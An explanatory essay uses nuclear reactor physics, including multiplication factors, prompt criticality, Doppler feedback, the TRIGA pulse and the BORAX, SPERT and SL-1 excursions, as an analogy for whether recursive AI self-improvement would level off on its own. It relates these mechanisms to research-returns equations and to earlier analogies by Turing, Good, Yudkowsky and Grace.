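# Self-limiting nuclear chain reactions as a model of a bounded AI takeoff

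## Chain reactions, AI self-improvement and why the two are compared

In a nuclear chain reaction, the splitting of one atomic nucleus sets off the splitting of others. In some reactors the reaction can begin to run away and then slow down on its own, because the heat and waste products of fission inhibit it. Forecasters use "AI takeoff" for a period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, so that progress builds on itself and becomes much faster. A takeoff would be bounded if its own effects slowed it down again, as heat slows a reactor. Writers have compared minds and thinking machines with piles of uranium since 1950, mostly to illustrate runaway growth, and have paid much less attention to the physics by which a reactor stops itself.

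### How a fission chain reaction grows

When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split into two fragments, a process called fission. This releases energy and, on average, about two and a half new neutrons. Some of these escape, other materials absorb some, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the power holds steady and the reactor is critical. If k is above 1, each round of fissions is larger than the last. Engineers often work with reactivity, which measures how far k is from 1 and equals (k − 1)/k, so a k of 1.0006 is a reactivity of about 0.0006.

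How fast the power rises also depends on the generation time, the time from one fission to the next. Nearly all neutrons are prompt, meaning that they appear at the moment of fission. *Reactor Operation Without Feedback Effects*, a set of MIT lecture notes, uses the example of an ordinary water-cooled reactor, where a prompt neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to slow down and cause another fission. A training page from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculates how the power would grow if all neutrons were prompt. With k at 1.012 and a generation time of 60 millionths of a second, the power would grow 7.4 times in a hundredth of a second and about 7 × 10^86 times in a full second. The observable universe holds about 10^80 atoms, so no real machine could sustain that growth for a second. The value of k must fall long before then, at the latest when the machine breaks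 apart.

Reactors are manageable because a few neutrons arrive late. Some fission fragments are unstable and release a neutron only after they decay, which takes 12.2 seconds on average in MIT's figures. These delayed neutrons make up 0.65 percent of the total. The rest, called prompt neutrons, take a ten-thousandth of a second. The mean generation time for all neutrons is therefore 0.079 seconds, nearly eight hundred times that of prompt neutrons alone.

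The average is useful only while the reaction needs delayed neutrons to sustain itself. MIT illustrates this with a critical reactor holding 10,000 neutrons, 9,935 of them prompt and 65 delayed. Adding reactivity equal to half the delayed fraction produces 10,033 neutrons in the next generation, 9,968 of them prompt. Since fewer than 10,000 are prompt, the reaction can't grow until the delayed neutrons appear. Adding one and a half times the delayed fraction produces 10,032 prompt neutrons, so the reaction grows without waiting for the delayed ones. Prompt criticality is the border between these two cases, where reactivity equals the delayed fraction. Engineers call that amount of reactivity one dollar.

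Doubling times on the two sides of the border show how much depends on it. For the lower case, MIT has an approximate formula for the reactor period, the time in which power grows by a factor of e, about 2.718:

period = (delayed fraction − reactivity) ÷ (0.1 per second × reactivity)

The 0.1 per second is roughly the rate at which the fragments that supply delayed neutrons decay. With a reactivity of 0.00325, the period is 0.00325 ÷ 0.000325, or 10 seconds. Multiplying by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives a doubling time of about 7 seconds, which is slow enough for a motor-driven control rod to handle. If the reactivity arrives all at once, the power first jumps, by a factor of two in this case, and then settles to that pace.

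In the upper case, with a reactivity of 0.00975, prompt neutrons alone gain 0.00975 − 0.0065 = 0.00325 per generation, and a generation lasts 0.0001 seconds. The period is therefore 0.0001 ÷ 0.00325, or 0.031 seconds, and the power doubles every 0.021 seconds, about 47 times a second. Although the two cases are equally far from the border, the power grows over three hundred times faster in the upper one.

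However, the Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), a US training handbook, describes prompt criticality as a convenient marker, with the reactor period changing smoothly through it. Some reactors can also cross it without being wrecked. The IAEA page mentions that operators of TRIGA research reactors, which have specially designed fuel, deliberately go past prompt criticality to produce short pulses of power. They can do so only because k does not stay at the value they set.

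### Feedback

Feedback occurs when the result of a process changes the process itself. It is positive when the change pushes further in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. It is negative when the change pushes back, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. A chain reaction at a fixed k is self-reinforcing in this loose sense, since neutrons make more neutrons. Reactor engineers use "feedback" more narrowly, for the effect of power on k or reactivity. If rising power lowers reactivity, the feedback is negative, and strong enough negative feedback will bring k back to 1 or below.

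Delayed neutrons affect how quickly a reactor's power rises for a given k but do not change k, so they are not feedback in this sense. In a reactor with delayed neutrons and no negative feedback, the power would rise slowly but keep rising. This distinction is easy to lose in discussions of AI, where many supposed limits may turn out to be delays.

Reactor feedback also takes effect only above a certain power level, which MIT calls the point of adding heat. A reactor can be critical at a few watts or less, but at that power the core absorbs the energy without a noticeable change in temperature, so k does not change.

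### The loop on the AI side

The AI version of the loop goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

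The argument gives good reason to expect a loop, but it does not settle how much each round would gain, and the explosion depends on that. Suppose the first round raises capability from 1 to 1.5, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. Capability then goes to 1.75 and 1.875, and it never passes 2. It levels off even though every machine designs a better one, as Good's argument requires.

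Economists who study research have an equation for the size of the gains. Charles Jones gave it its usual form in the 1990s, and writers on AI have taken it over:

dA/dt = (effort)^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software quality, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, as set by algorithms, data and training methods. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more effort goes in at one time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is below 1, the gain is smaller because they duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, (effort)^λ × A^(−β), so if β is above zero, a research staff of constant size makes slower and slower proportional progress.

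If AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays the same, research effort is proportional to A, the amount of AI work the chips can do. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, written r, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

As an illustration, let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.5, so that r is 1.2. Each doubling of A then takes about 93 percent (2^(−0.1)) as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, roughly fifteen times the first, so in the equation A becomes infinite on a definite date. This means that some quantity the equation holds constant has to change before then, and the infinity should be taken no more literally than the 10^86 in the reactor calculation. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11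 percent longer than the last. Capability still grows without any ceiling, but its proportional growth rate declines.

The thresholds r = 1 and k = 1 are different. When k is below 1, the number of neutrons shrinks, but software with r below 1 keeps improving. Software improves exponentially when r is exactly 1, as the neutron count does in a pile with a constant k above 1. The closest counterpart to r is the sign of the reactor's feedback. An r above 1 resembles a reactor in which rising power raises k, and an r below 1 resembles one in which rising power lowers it. This match is also imperfect, because a reactor's k can fall below 1 and shut the reaction down, while the growth rate in the equation never reaches zero. Estimates of the real r vary widely.

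### Who drew the comparison

Turing was the first to make the comparison, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He likened an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile from outside. In a pile below critical size the disturbance dies away, and in a large enough pile it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a small proportion were supercritical and may build a whole theory out of one suggestion, and he asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine. The average number of ideas produced in reply to one idea corresponds to k, the neutron multiplication factor. However, Turing's analogy counts ideas within a single mind and does not cover machines that design their successors. I. J. Good added that step in 1965.

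Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, compared the two in November 2008, during an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how abruptly AI might advance. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses Enrico Fermi's first reactor as an example of a cycle, a process that feeds its output back in as input. A cycle can produce abrupt changes even though it repeats one smooth operation. A pile with a neutron multiplication factor, k, of 0.9994 and a pile with a k of 1.0006 differ by one layer of bricks or a foot of control rod, but the reaction grows only in the second. Yudkowsky called the analogy with self-improving AI inexact, because each discovery is different from the last and nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. He therefore argued that the growth of an AI should be less regular and less calculable than that of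 a uranium pile. He added that, looking from far enough away, one might still ask, "What is the AI's average neutron multiplication factor?"

Readers objected immediately in the comments beneath the essay. One pointed out that Hanson had no need to dispute anything in the Fermi story. Another, more sympathetic, said that Fermi had a precise mechanism and tested predictions, while Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model that quantified the AI case. The second complaint was fair in 2008. The growth equation partly provides such a model, but its exponents are hard to measure.

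Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop, addresses a different confusion about the analogy in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best nuclear weapon was 4,500 times as effective. Someone who vaguely remembers that AI is "like nuclear weapons" may infer that AI will arrive in a comparable jump. Grace argues that the analogy is instead about how a single pile changes from nearly inert to highly reactive as its builders add material. She attributes the jump in weapons to a move from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources with nothing in between, and sees no obvious counterpart in AI. This seems right, and it limits the comparison to how one self-reinforcing process behaves near its threshold.

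### Chicago Pile-1

The pile in Yudkowsky's story was Chicago Pile-1, which Fermi's group built in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football stadium. It was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide set into them. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Cadmium strips, which absorb neutrons, slid into slots in the stack to hold the reaction back.

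Fermi knew beforehand roughly at which layer the pile would become critical. During construction, the group exposed a piece of indium foil near the pile's centre every night and measured the next morning how radioactive it had become. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a wartime report that the US Atomic Energy Commission released a decade later, describes how they combined these readings with the size of the pile into a number that would reach zero when the pile became critical. It was 390 after 15 layers, 149 after 36 and 9.5 after 54. Extrapolating from these values put the critical point at layer 56, and the builders stopped at 57. With all the cadmium removed, the reproduction factor k was about 1.0006.

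On 2 December 1942 George Weil, a young physicist, drew out the last rod in stages. The Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which draws on interviews with people who were there, reports that after each pull the counters sped up and then steadied at levels Fermi had predicted. They steadied because k was still below 1, not because of any feedback. Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, and below criticality each of them starts a chain that dies out. The average chain adds up to 1 + k + k² and so on, which equals 1/(1 − k), or 100 fissions at a k of 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Late that morning an automatic safety rod, set to trip at too low a level, slammed into the pile, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At about 3:25 p.m. Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and this time the trace kept rising without levelling off.

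Accounts of what followed disagree. In the usual version, which the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* shares in part, the pile ran for 28 minutes, and Yudkowsky writes that its power doubled every two minutes. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) says the pile was critical for only four and a half minutes, and the Nuclear Museum, a history site, says less than five. Fermi reports a doubling about every minute with all the cadmium out, and a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. MIT's formula supports the shorter doubling time, since a k of 1.0006 gives a period of 98 seconds and a doubling time of 68. The two-minute figure may come from the physicist Henry Smyth, who explained "relaxation time" as the time to double in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project. Weil's rod may also have still been partly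 in the pile, which would have slowed the rise.

The sources agree that the power reached only about half a watt. Heat did not limit the reaction at any stage. The pile had no cooling system and needed none, since half a watt for the whole 28 minutes is 840 joules, which would warm some 330 tonnes of graphite by about four millionths of a degree. Fermi lists changes in atmospheric pressure as the main disturbance to k that an operator had to correct. Ten days later the group took the pile up to about 200 watts and stopped there because of the radiation reaching people in and around the building.

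Control rods ended the first run. According to Fermi's report, the automatic safety device tripped; according to the Department of Energy, Fermi called for the emergency rod, "Zip", at 3:53. Either way, people had installed the means of stopping the reaction in advance, and nothing in the reaction itself was bringing it to an end. Fermi also described the restraint as external in a 1952 newspaper article that the Department of Energy reprints. He compared an atomic pile to a rubbish heap catching fire by spontaneous combustion, and the cadmium rods to a pipe of cold water run through the heap.

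Later retellings that use the story to discuss AI follow this pattern. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It stresses that Fermi stopped well short of prompt criticality because he understood the rules, and that low power spared him many complications of working reactors. It mentions in passing that a reactor can be designed to slow down when it overheats, but its main concern is the opposite possibility, that some unknown effect might have raised k as the neutrons multiplied. It responds to talk of natural limits by arguing that a limit may exist and still be far too high to help.

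The Chicago experiment illustrates a threshold well, but it is a poor guide to what happens afterward, because the experimenters kept the pile at power levels too low for a reactor's feedbacks to be noticeable. Among reactors that run hot, some respond to a burst of power within thousandths of a second, some settle at a steady level as their water warms, and a by-product of fission can suppress the reaction hours later. The question is whether AI systems that improve AI would face comparable limits, such as diminishing returns to research, a limited supply of chips or the difficulty of coordinating many workers. Judging any such effect, in a reactor or in AI, requires knowing what it depends on, how fast it acts, how strong it is, and whether the system can get around it.

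## Doppler broadening: how a reactor power burst ends itself

Once a reactor passes prompt criticality, its power can double dozens of times a second, too fast for an operator or a motor-driven control rod to respond. Some reactors survive such bursts undamaged because their fuel loses reactivity as it heats up. In fuel with a lot of uranium-238, this happens mainly through Doppler broadening.

### Why hot fuel absorbs more neutrons

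Uranium-238 makes up more than 95 percent of the uranium in an ordinary power reactor. Slow neutrons almost never split it, but it can capture them, and a captured neutron causes no further fission. Capture is most likely within certain narrow ranges of neutron energy, called resonances. Neutrons leave a fission with around two million electronvolts of energy, and in a water-cooled reactor most of them have to slow to a few hundredths of an electronvolt before they split uranium-235. As they slow, they pass through the resonances, where uranium-238 can capture them. One of the strongest resonances is at 6.67 electronvolts and is only about 0.03 electronvolts wide.

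Whether a nucleus captures a neutron depends on their relative speed, and the nuclei in the fuel are always moving. A neutron of 6.67 electronvolts travels at about 36 kilometres per second, while uranium nuclei at room temperature move at up to a couple of hundred metres per second. The collision is faster if the nucleus is moving towards the neutron and slower if it is moving away, by up to about half a percent. Because energy goes with the square of speed, the collision energy shifts by up to about 1 percent, or 0.07 electronvolts, which is more than the width of the resonance. Neutrons with energies just above or below the resonance, which would otherwise have escaped, therefore have some chance of capture. This is called Doppler broadening because relative motion also causes the Doppler shift in a siren's pitch as an ambulance drives past. Hotter nuclei move faster, which widens the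 band of energies at which neutrons are likely to be captured.

Heat also lowers the resonance, leaving the area under the peak unchanged. Hot fuel still captures more neutrons in total because cold fuel already captures nearly every neutron at the centre of the peak. The chance that a lump of fuel captures a neutron crossing it is 1 − e^(−s), where s measures how strongly the lump absorbs at that neutron's energy. Take a simplified resonance in which s is 7 across a band of energies one unit wide. The lump captures 99.9 percent of the neutrons in that band. If heat halves s and doubles the width, the lump captures 97 percent of the neutrons in a band two units wide, which is nearly twice as many. The extra captures leave fewer neutrons to cause fissions, so k falls.

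All this happens almost at once because the heat is released inside the fuel itself. Most of the energy of a fission goes into the two fragments, which stop within about a hundredth of a millimetre. General Electric's *Additional Analysis of the SL-1 Excursion* (1962), an investigation of a fatal reactor accident, assumes that 86 percent of the energy appears promptly in the fuel plates. The water around the fuel warms only after heat has passed through the metal cladding, which can take longer than the burst lasts.

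The effect weakens as the fuel gets hotter. The width of the smeared band grows with the square root of the absolute temperature, so the fuel has to reach about 900 °C for the band to be twice as wide as it is at 20 °C. The effect also depends on the fuel containing uranium-238. Some research and test reactors use highly enriched uranium, which is mostly uranium-235, so Doppler broadening does very little to limit their power bursts.

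There is strong evidence that Doppler broadening ends power bursts in ordinary low-enriched fuel. The Special Power Excursion Reactor Tests (SPERT) in Idaho deliberately set off power bursts and measured what ended them. In a uranium oxide core that started cold, Doppler broadening accounted for 85 to 95 percent of the reactivity lost by the time the power peaked, in bursts with initial periods from a second down to a hundredth of a second. A later test reactor, the Power Burst Facility, relied on Doppler broadening to end bursts of up to 100,000 megawatts, and its control rods went in only afterwards.

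### Why a burst releases twice the energy of its peak

The size of a burst follows from a short calculation, which goes by the names Nordheim–Fuchs and Fuchs–Hansen. Ravnik (2026), in *Reactor Physics of Pulsing*, derives it for research reactors. Let P be the power and E the energy released since the burst began. Let x be the amount by which the reactivity exceeds prompt criticality at the start, ℓ the generation time of prompt neutrons, and c the reactivity that the core loses for each unit of energy released. Then

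dP/dt = (x − cE)P/ℓ

At first E is close to zero, and the power grows by a factor of e every ℓ/x seconds. As energy builds up in the fuel, cE cancels more and more of x. Power is the rate at which energy appears, so dE/dt = P, and dividing the first equation by the second removes time altogether:

dP/dE = (x − cE)/ℓ

Starting from a negligible power, this integrates to

P = (xE − cE²/2)/ℓ

This is a parabola in E. The power is zero at E = 0 and E = 2x/c and peaks halfway between, at E = x/c, where it equals x²/(2cℓ). The burst therefore releases twice as much energy in total as it had released by the time the power peaked.

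In this model, the second half of the burst is unavoidable. At the peak, the fuel has warmed just enough to cancel the excess reactivity, so the power stops rising, but it is still heating the fuel at the maximum rate. Only the energy released after the peak takes the prompt reaction below the level at which it can sustain itself. By the end, the reactivity is as far below prompt criticality as it was above it at the start.

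The total energy released, 2x/c, does not depend on the generation time. If prompt neutrons took a tenth as long to cause the next fission, the power would peak ten times higher and the burst would last a tenth as long. Doubling x doubles the energy and quadruples the peak power.

The derivation assumes that the control rod has finished moving before the fuel warms, that no heat leaves the fuel during the burst, that c is constant, that delayed neutrons contribute nothing, and that the core can be treated as a single point. Ravnik warns that the model breaks down for small insertions. For an insertion of exactly one dollar, it predicts no energy release, although a real reactor would keep heating up because of its delayed neutrons.

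The factor of two holds only when the feedback grows in proportion to the energy. If the lost reactivity is cEⁿ, the same integration gives a final energy of (n + 1)^(1/n) times the energy at the peak, which is 1.73 times for n = 2 and 1.50 times for n = 4. The more steeply the feedback rises with energy, the smaller the share of the energy released after the peak. General Electric found the same tendency on an analogue computer, with feedback that began only once the fuel had reached a set temperature. The share released before the peak was 56 percent when the feedback varied with the first power of energy, 61 percent with the second and 70 percent with the fourth.

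### A TRIGA pulse, worked through

In the 1950s, General Atomics developed the TRIGA, a research reactor that operators pulse on purpose. Its designers wanted a reactor safe enough to give to teenagers as a toy, according to *Reactor operation induced thermal effects on neutron flux measurements* (2026).

The TRIGA reactor's safety comes mostly from the hydrogen in its fuel, a solid mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride. Much of the material that slows the neutrons is therefore inside the fuel and heats up with it. As the IAEA's *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics* explains, each hydrogen atom vibrates in a cage of zirconium atoms and can give up energy only in units of about 0.14 electronvolts. A slow neutron carries about 0.025 electronvolts. In hot fuel, more of the hydrogen atoms are vibrating strongly, so a slow neutron is more likely to pick up one of these units and speed up. Faster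 neutrons travel farther before uranium absorbs them, so more of them escape from the fuel rod, and the water and other materials outside absorb a larger share.

According to the IAEA module, reactivity in a standard core with steel cladding falls by a total of 12.1 × 10⁻⁵ for each degree the fuel warms. Neutron escape from the fuel rods accounts for 8.2 of the 12.1, neutron escape from the core as a whole for 2.1, and Doppler broadening for 1.8. All three effects respond to fuel temperature and act without the water having to warm first.

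Suppose an operator adds two dollars of reactivity, close to the 1.994 dollars of the IAEA's typical pulse. Ravnik gives a delayed fraction of about 0.007 and a generation time of 40 millionths of a second. The first dollar only brings the reactor to prompt criticality, so x is the remaining dollar, or about 0.007.

The value of c depends on how much heat it takes to warm the fuel. According to the IAEA, a standard fuel element contains 38 grams of uranium-235, in an alloy that is 8.5 percent uranium enriched to 20 percent. An element therefore holds about 2.2 kilograms of alloy, and a core of 57 elements holds about 127 kilograms. With a heat capacity of 0.4 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, a round figure for this kind of fuel, warming the core by one degree takes about 51 kilojoules. Dividing 12.1 × 10⁻⁵ by 51 kilojoules gives a c of about 0.00237 per megajoule.

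| Quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time for power to grow by a factor of e | ℓ/x | 5.7 milliseconds |
| Energy released by the peak | x/c | about 3 megajoules |
| Average fuel warming by the peak | | 58 °C |
| Peak power | x²/(2cℓ) | about 260 megawatts |
| Width of the burst at half its height | 3.5ℓ/x | 20 milliseconds |
| Total energy | 2x/c | about 6 megajoules |
| Average fuel warming by the end | | 116 °C |

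The fuel near the centre of the core gets hotter than these averages, but an average rise of 116 degrees is still small for a reactor whose power went from 100 watts to hundreds of megawatts in about a tenth of a second. If Doppler broadening had been the only feedback, the same pulse would have had to warm the fuel by nearly 800 degrees on average.

Real TRIGA pulses are about this size. *TRIGA-SPEC* (2008), which describes experiments at the TRIGA reactor in Mainz, Germany, gives a steady power of 100 kilowatts and pulses of up to 250 megawatts that last 30 milliseconds. The Mainz core has 76 elements, so the figures need not match exactly. Such a pulse releases at most about 7.5 megajoules, which the reactor would take 75 seconds to produce at its steady power.

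The reactor does not shut down when the burst ends. In the model, the core starts one dollar plus x above critical and loses 2x, leaving it at one dollar minus x. After a two-dollar pulse it is almost exactly critical. After a smaller pulse it is still slightly above critical and runs on its delayed neutrons until further warming steadies the power. After a larger pulse it is subcritical, but the reactivity returns as the fuel cools. Ravnik cites both cases as the reason operators drop the control rods about five seconds after a pulse. They then typically let the fuel cool for 15 minutes before the next one.

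### BORAX and SPERT

TRIGA pulses stay within the fuel's limits. In the 1950s and 1960s, American engineers also tested reactors beyond such limits, mostly with highly enriched fuel, in which Doppler broadening has little effect.

Argonne National Laboratory ran the BORAX experiments in the Idaho desert to test how well a water-cooled reactor could protect itself from a sudden rise in reactivity. BORAX-I was a small core of aluminium-clad fuel plates in an open tank. Its main feedback was steam, which pushed water out of the core and left fewer neutrons slow enough to cause fission. Dietrich's *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* describes the method. Operators in a trailer half a mile away brought the reactor to about one watt, and then springs threw the central control rod out through the bottom of the core. The other rods stayed out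 for 1 to 20 seconds to give the power time to limit itself.

In 1953 the group gradually shortened the period to 5 milliseconds, with an excess reactivity of about 2.1 percent. The power limited itself each time, but the shortest burst threw water about thirty feet into the air and bent the fuel plates enough to jam the control rods. The group straightened the plates, but they stayed weak, and even mild tests deformed them.

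With a replacement reactor on the way, the group decided to finish with a test that would damage the core. They chose a rod worth about 4 percent in reactivity, roughly six times the delayed neutron fraction, and expected the burst to release about 80 megajoules and melt about 4 percent of the fuel plates. On 22 July 1954 the burst had a period of 2.6 milliseconds, peaked at between 13 and 20 gigawatts and released about 135 megajoules. Most of the core melted, the tank burst, and fragments landed 200 feet away or farther. The explosion also carried away the structure that held the rod mechanism.

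The nuclear reaction stopped before the explosion. High-speed cameras recorded a flash of light from the tank that lasted about three milliseconds and ended before any debris came into view. Dietrich concluded that the nuclear burst ended before the core had moved very far. By then the energy, about as much as in four litres of petrol, was in the fuel plates, and the explosion came from the hot metal's effect on the water.

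Dietrich attributed the failed prediction to the uncertainties of extrapolating from milder bursts. Later work at SPERT had similar trouble. *SPERT I Destructive Test Program Safety Analysis Report* covers tests with periods between 10 and 5 milliseconds, in which fuel plates bent, their cladding cracked and some fuel melted. As the period shortened, peak power followed roughly the same trend, but burst energy, temperature and pressure departed from their earlier trends, so monitoring peak power alone would have missed the change.

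The SPERT team destroyed this core on 5 November 1962. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's film *SPERT Destructive Test* records that it was an aluminium plate core with highly enriched fuel. A reactivity insertion of about 3.5 dollars produced a period of 3.2 milliseconds and a burst of about 31 megajoules. The power rose, peaked and fell in the usual self-limiting way. About 15 milliseconds after the peak, when the burst was nearly over, a sharp pressure pulse demolished the core and bulged the reactor vessel.

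### SL-1

By then a similar burst had killed three people. On 3 January 1961, the three-man crew of SL-1, a small US Army power reactor in Idaho, were reassembling the control rod drives during a shutdown. The job required them to lift the central rod a short way by hand, but they lifted it about 20 inches, which added about 2.4 percent of reactivity and put the reactor on a period of about 4 milliseconds. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report* describes the accident as the only known fatal reactor accident in the United States.

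Nobody survived to explain why the rod moved so far. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*, investigators built a mock-up and had men of different strengths try to lift a rod of the same weight. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 Thru July 1962* concluded that lifting by hand could explain the accident and found no other explanation that fitted the evidence.

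The SL-1 burst released about 130 megajoules, four times as much as the SPERT burst of 1962, although the reactivity added was about the same. Much of the difference came from SL-1's slower feedback. Steam was the main feedback available, and water starts to boil only some 3 to 5 milliseconds after the surface of a fuel plate reaches boiling temperature. The cladding, 0.035 inches thick, also slowed the flow of heat to the water. Each bubble reduced reactivity only slightly, so SL-1 needed a lot of steam, which General Electric estimated would have taken at least 6 milliseconds to produce.

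While power grows exponentially, the energy released grows by a factor of e in each period. At a period of 4 milliseconds, a delay of 6 milliseconds multiplies the energy by e^(6/4), or about 4.5. At a period of 60 milliseconds, the same delay would add only about 10 percent. Steam that controls a slow burst can therefore come too late for a fast one. Doppler broadening avoids this problem because its delay is negligible at any period a reactor can reach.

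At SL-1 the centres of the hottest fuel plates probably passed 2,000 °C and vaporised before enough steam had formed to stop the reaction. The plates burst and threw hot metal into the water, which flashed to steam and left the core. On this account, the destruction of the fuel was the feedback that ended the reaction. This is an inference from simulations that the investigators adjusted to release 130 megajoules, though the melted and vaporised fuel supports it. At BORAX, by contrast, General Electric thinks that ordinary steam stopped the rise in power before the plates disintegrated. The expanding steam at SL-1 drove the water above the core upwards like a hammer, with pressures of up to 10,000 pounds per square inch, and the whole reactor vessel jumped about nine feet.

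### What the bound depends on

In the burst model, the total energy release is at most 2x/c. If the fuel can absorb energy D before it melts or bursts, it survives only when x is less than cD/2. Negative feedback guarantees that the release has a limit, but not that this limit is below D, because c and D are properties of the core, while x depends on how much reactivity is added. Even a TRIGA can damage its fuel if the energy of a pulse exceeds the design limit.

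This protection has limits. A larger insertion of reactivity raises the bound in direct proportion. As the fuel cools, it regains the reactivity it lost by heating, so the power can start rising again if a rod is left out. In reactors that depend on steam for feedback, a shorter period means more energy is released before the feedback begins. Fuel with little uranium-238 has little Doppler feedback.

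After SL-1, General Electric recommended that designers consider how cladding thickness affects a burst, since thinner cladding would have greatly reduced the maximum power. Its main recommendation on control rods was that moving any single rod should not be able to make a reactor critical when all the other rods are in their least reactive positions.

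## Temperature and void coefficients: how a reactor settles at a steady power

A power burst lasts a fraction of a second, but a power station has to run at a steady level for months. The heating that ends a burst also keeps a power station steady. When power rises, the fuel and the water around it warm up, which lowers reactivity until k is back at 1 and power stops rising. Engineers can calculate the power level at which this happens if they know how much each degree of warming lowers reactivity.

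### Fuel, water and steam

A temperature coefficient is the change in reactivity when some material in the core warms by one degree. A reactor has several because its materials are at different temperatures and respond differently to heat, as the Department of Energy handbook *Reactivity Coefficients* (1993) explains. Engineers measure these changes in pcm, or hundred-thousandths. One dollar of reactivity, the amount that makes a reactor prompt critical, is about 650 pcm.

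The most common power reactor is the pressurised-water reactor. Its water cools the core and acts as the moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. High pressure keeps the water from boiling freely, and the water passes its heat to a second circuit, which makes steam for the turbine. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes typical coefficients for one such design in its *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*.

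The fuel coefficient comes from Doppler broadening and is always negative. Between zero and full power, the fuel in the NRC's example warms by about 440 °C, which reduces reactivity by 1,025 pcm, an average of 2.3 pcm per degree. As in a burst, the effect is almost immediate. As the core ages, the fuel pellets swell and the cladding creeps inwards until the two touch. Heat then escapes more easily, so the fuel runs cooler at a given power and each extra percent of power reduces reactivity slightly less.

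The moderator coefficient comes mainly from the expansion of the water. Warmer water has fewer molecules between the fuel rods, so neutrons travel farther before they slow down. More of them leak out of the core, and uranium-238 captures more of them as they slow. At 260 °C, each degree of warming in pure water lowers reactivity by about 31 pcm, over ten times the average for the fuel. However, the water's temperature varies much less than the fuel's. It also responds later, because heat takes some seconds to leave a ceramic fuel pellet and pass through the cladding.

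The void coefficient measures the effect of steam bubbles, which thin out the water more than warming does. For each percent of the water's volume that turns to steam, it ranges from −30 pcm in a cool new core to −250 pcm in a hot old one. Bubbles fill only about half a percent of a pressurised-water core, so their total effect is at most 125 pcm. The void coefficient matters far more in a boiling-water reactor, which makes its steam inside the core. The effect is delayed because heat takes time to reach the water and boil it, and this delay was too long in the SL-1 accident.

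The sum of the three effects is the power coefficient, the reactivity lost for each extra percent of power. In the NRC's design it is negative throughout the life of the core. The proportions differ in other reactors. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text for a Canadian design, describes the coolant temperature effect as normally very small and the fuel temperature effect as the most important part of the total.

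### Too little water or too much

The sign of the moderator coefficient depends on the ratio of water to fuel in the core. Adding water to a core with very little raises k, because more neutrons slow down before uranium-238 can capture them. But water also absorbs some slow neutrons, so beyond a certain ratio, adding more lowers k. A core below that ratio is under-moderated, and one above it is over-moderated.

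Warming pushes water out of the core, which moves an under-moderated core further from the best water-to-fuel ratio and lowers its reactivity. An over-moderated core moves closer to that ratio and gains reactivity. The Department of Energy handbook notes that designers usually choose an under-moderated core so that warming lowers reactivity.

A fresh core holds enough fuel for many months, and operators offset the surplus reactivity by dissolving boric acid in the water, since boron absorbs neutrons. When the water warms and expands, some of the boron leaves the core with it, which adds reactivity. At 260 °C, one degree of warming lowers reactivity by about 14 pcm with 500 parts per million of boron, compared with 31 pcm without boron. Above roughly 1,400 parts per million, the moderator coefficient becomes positive.

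Westinghouse reactors once had to operate with a negative moderator coefficient. Utilities then asked for cores that could run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, which takes more fuel and therefore more boron. Revised operating rules now allow a positive coefficient under certain conditions. According to the NRC manual, a positive coefficient makes a core less stable. Westinghouse's newer AP1000 returns to the older practice, at least for its first load of fuel. Its *Design Control Document* specifies negative fuel and moderator coefficients at power to meet a US licensing criterion on feedback.

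### Where the power stops

In its worked examples, the NRC manual uses a loss of 10 pcm for each percentage point of power, through the fuel, and 36 pcm for each degree the water warms (20 per degree Fahrenheit). At any steady power the net reactivity is zero, so whatever an operator adds must equal what heating takes away:

reactivity added = 10 × (rise in power) + 36 × (rise in water temperature)

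Suppose a reactor is running at 50 percent power and an operator pulls a control rod out far enough to add 100 pcm of reactivity, about 15 cents. Without feedback, the power would keep doubling about every 38 seconds, according to the formula for the reactor period. With feedback, if the water stays at the same temperature, the hotter fuel cancels all 100 pcm once power has risen ten percentage points, so the reactor levels off at 60 percent with k at 1 again.

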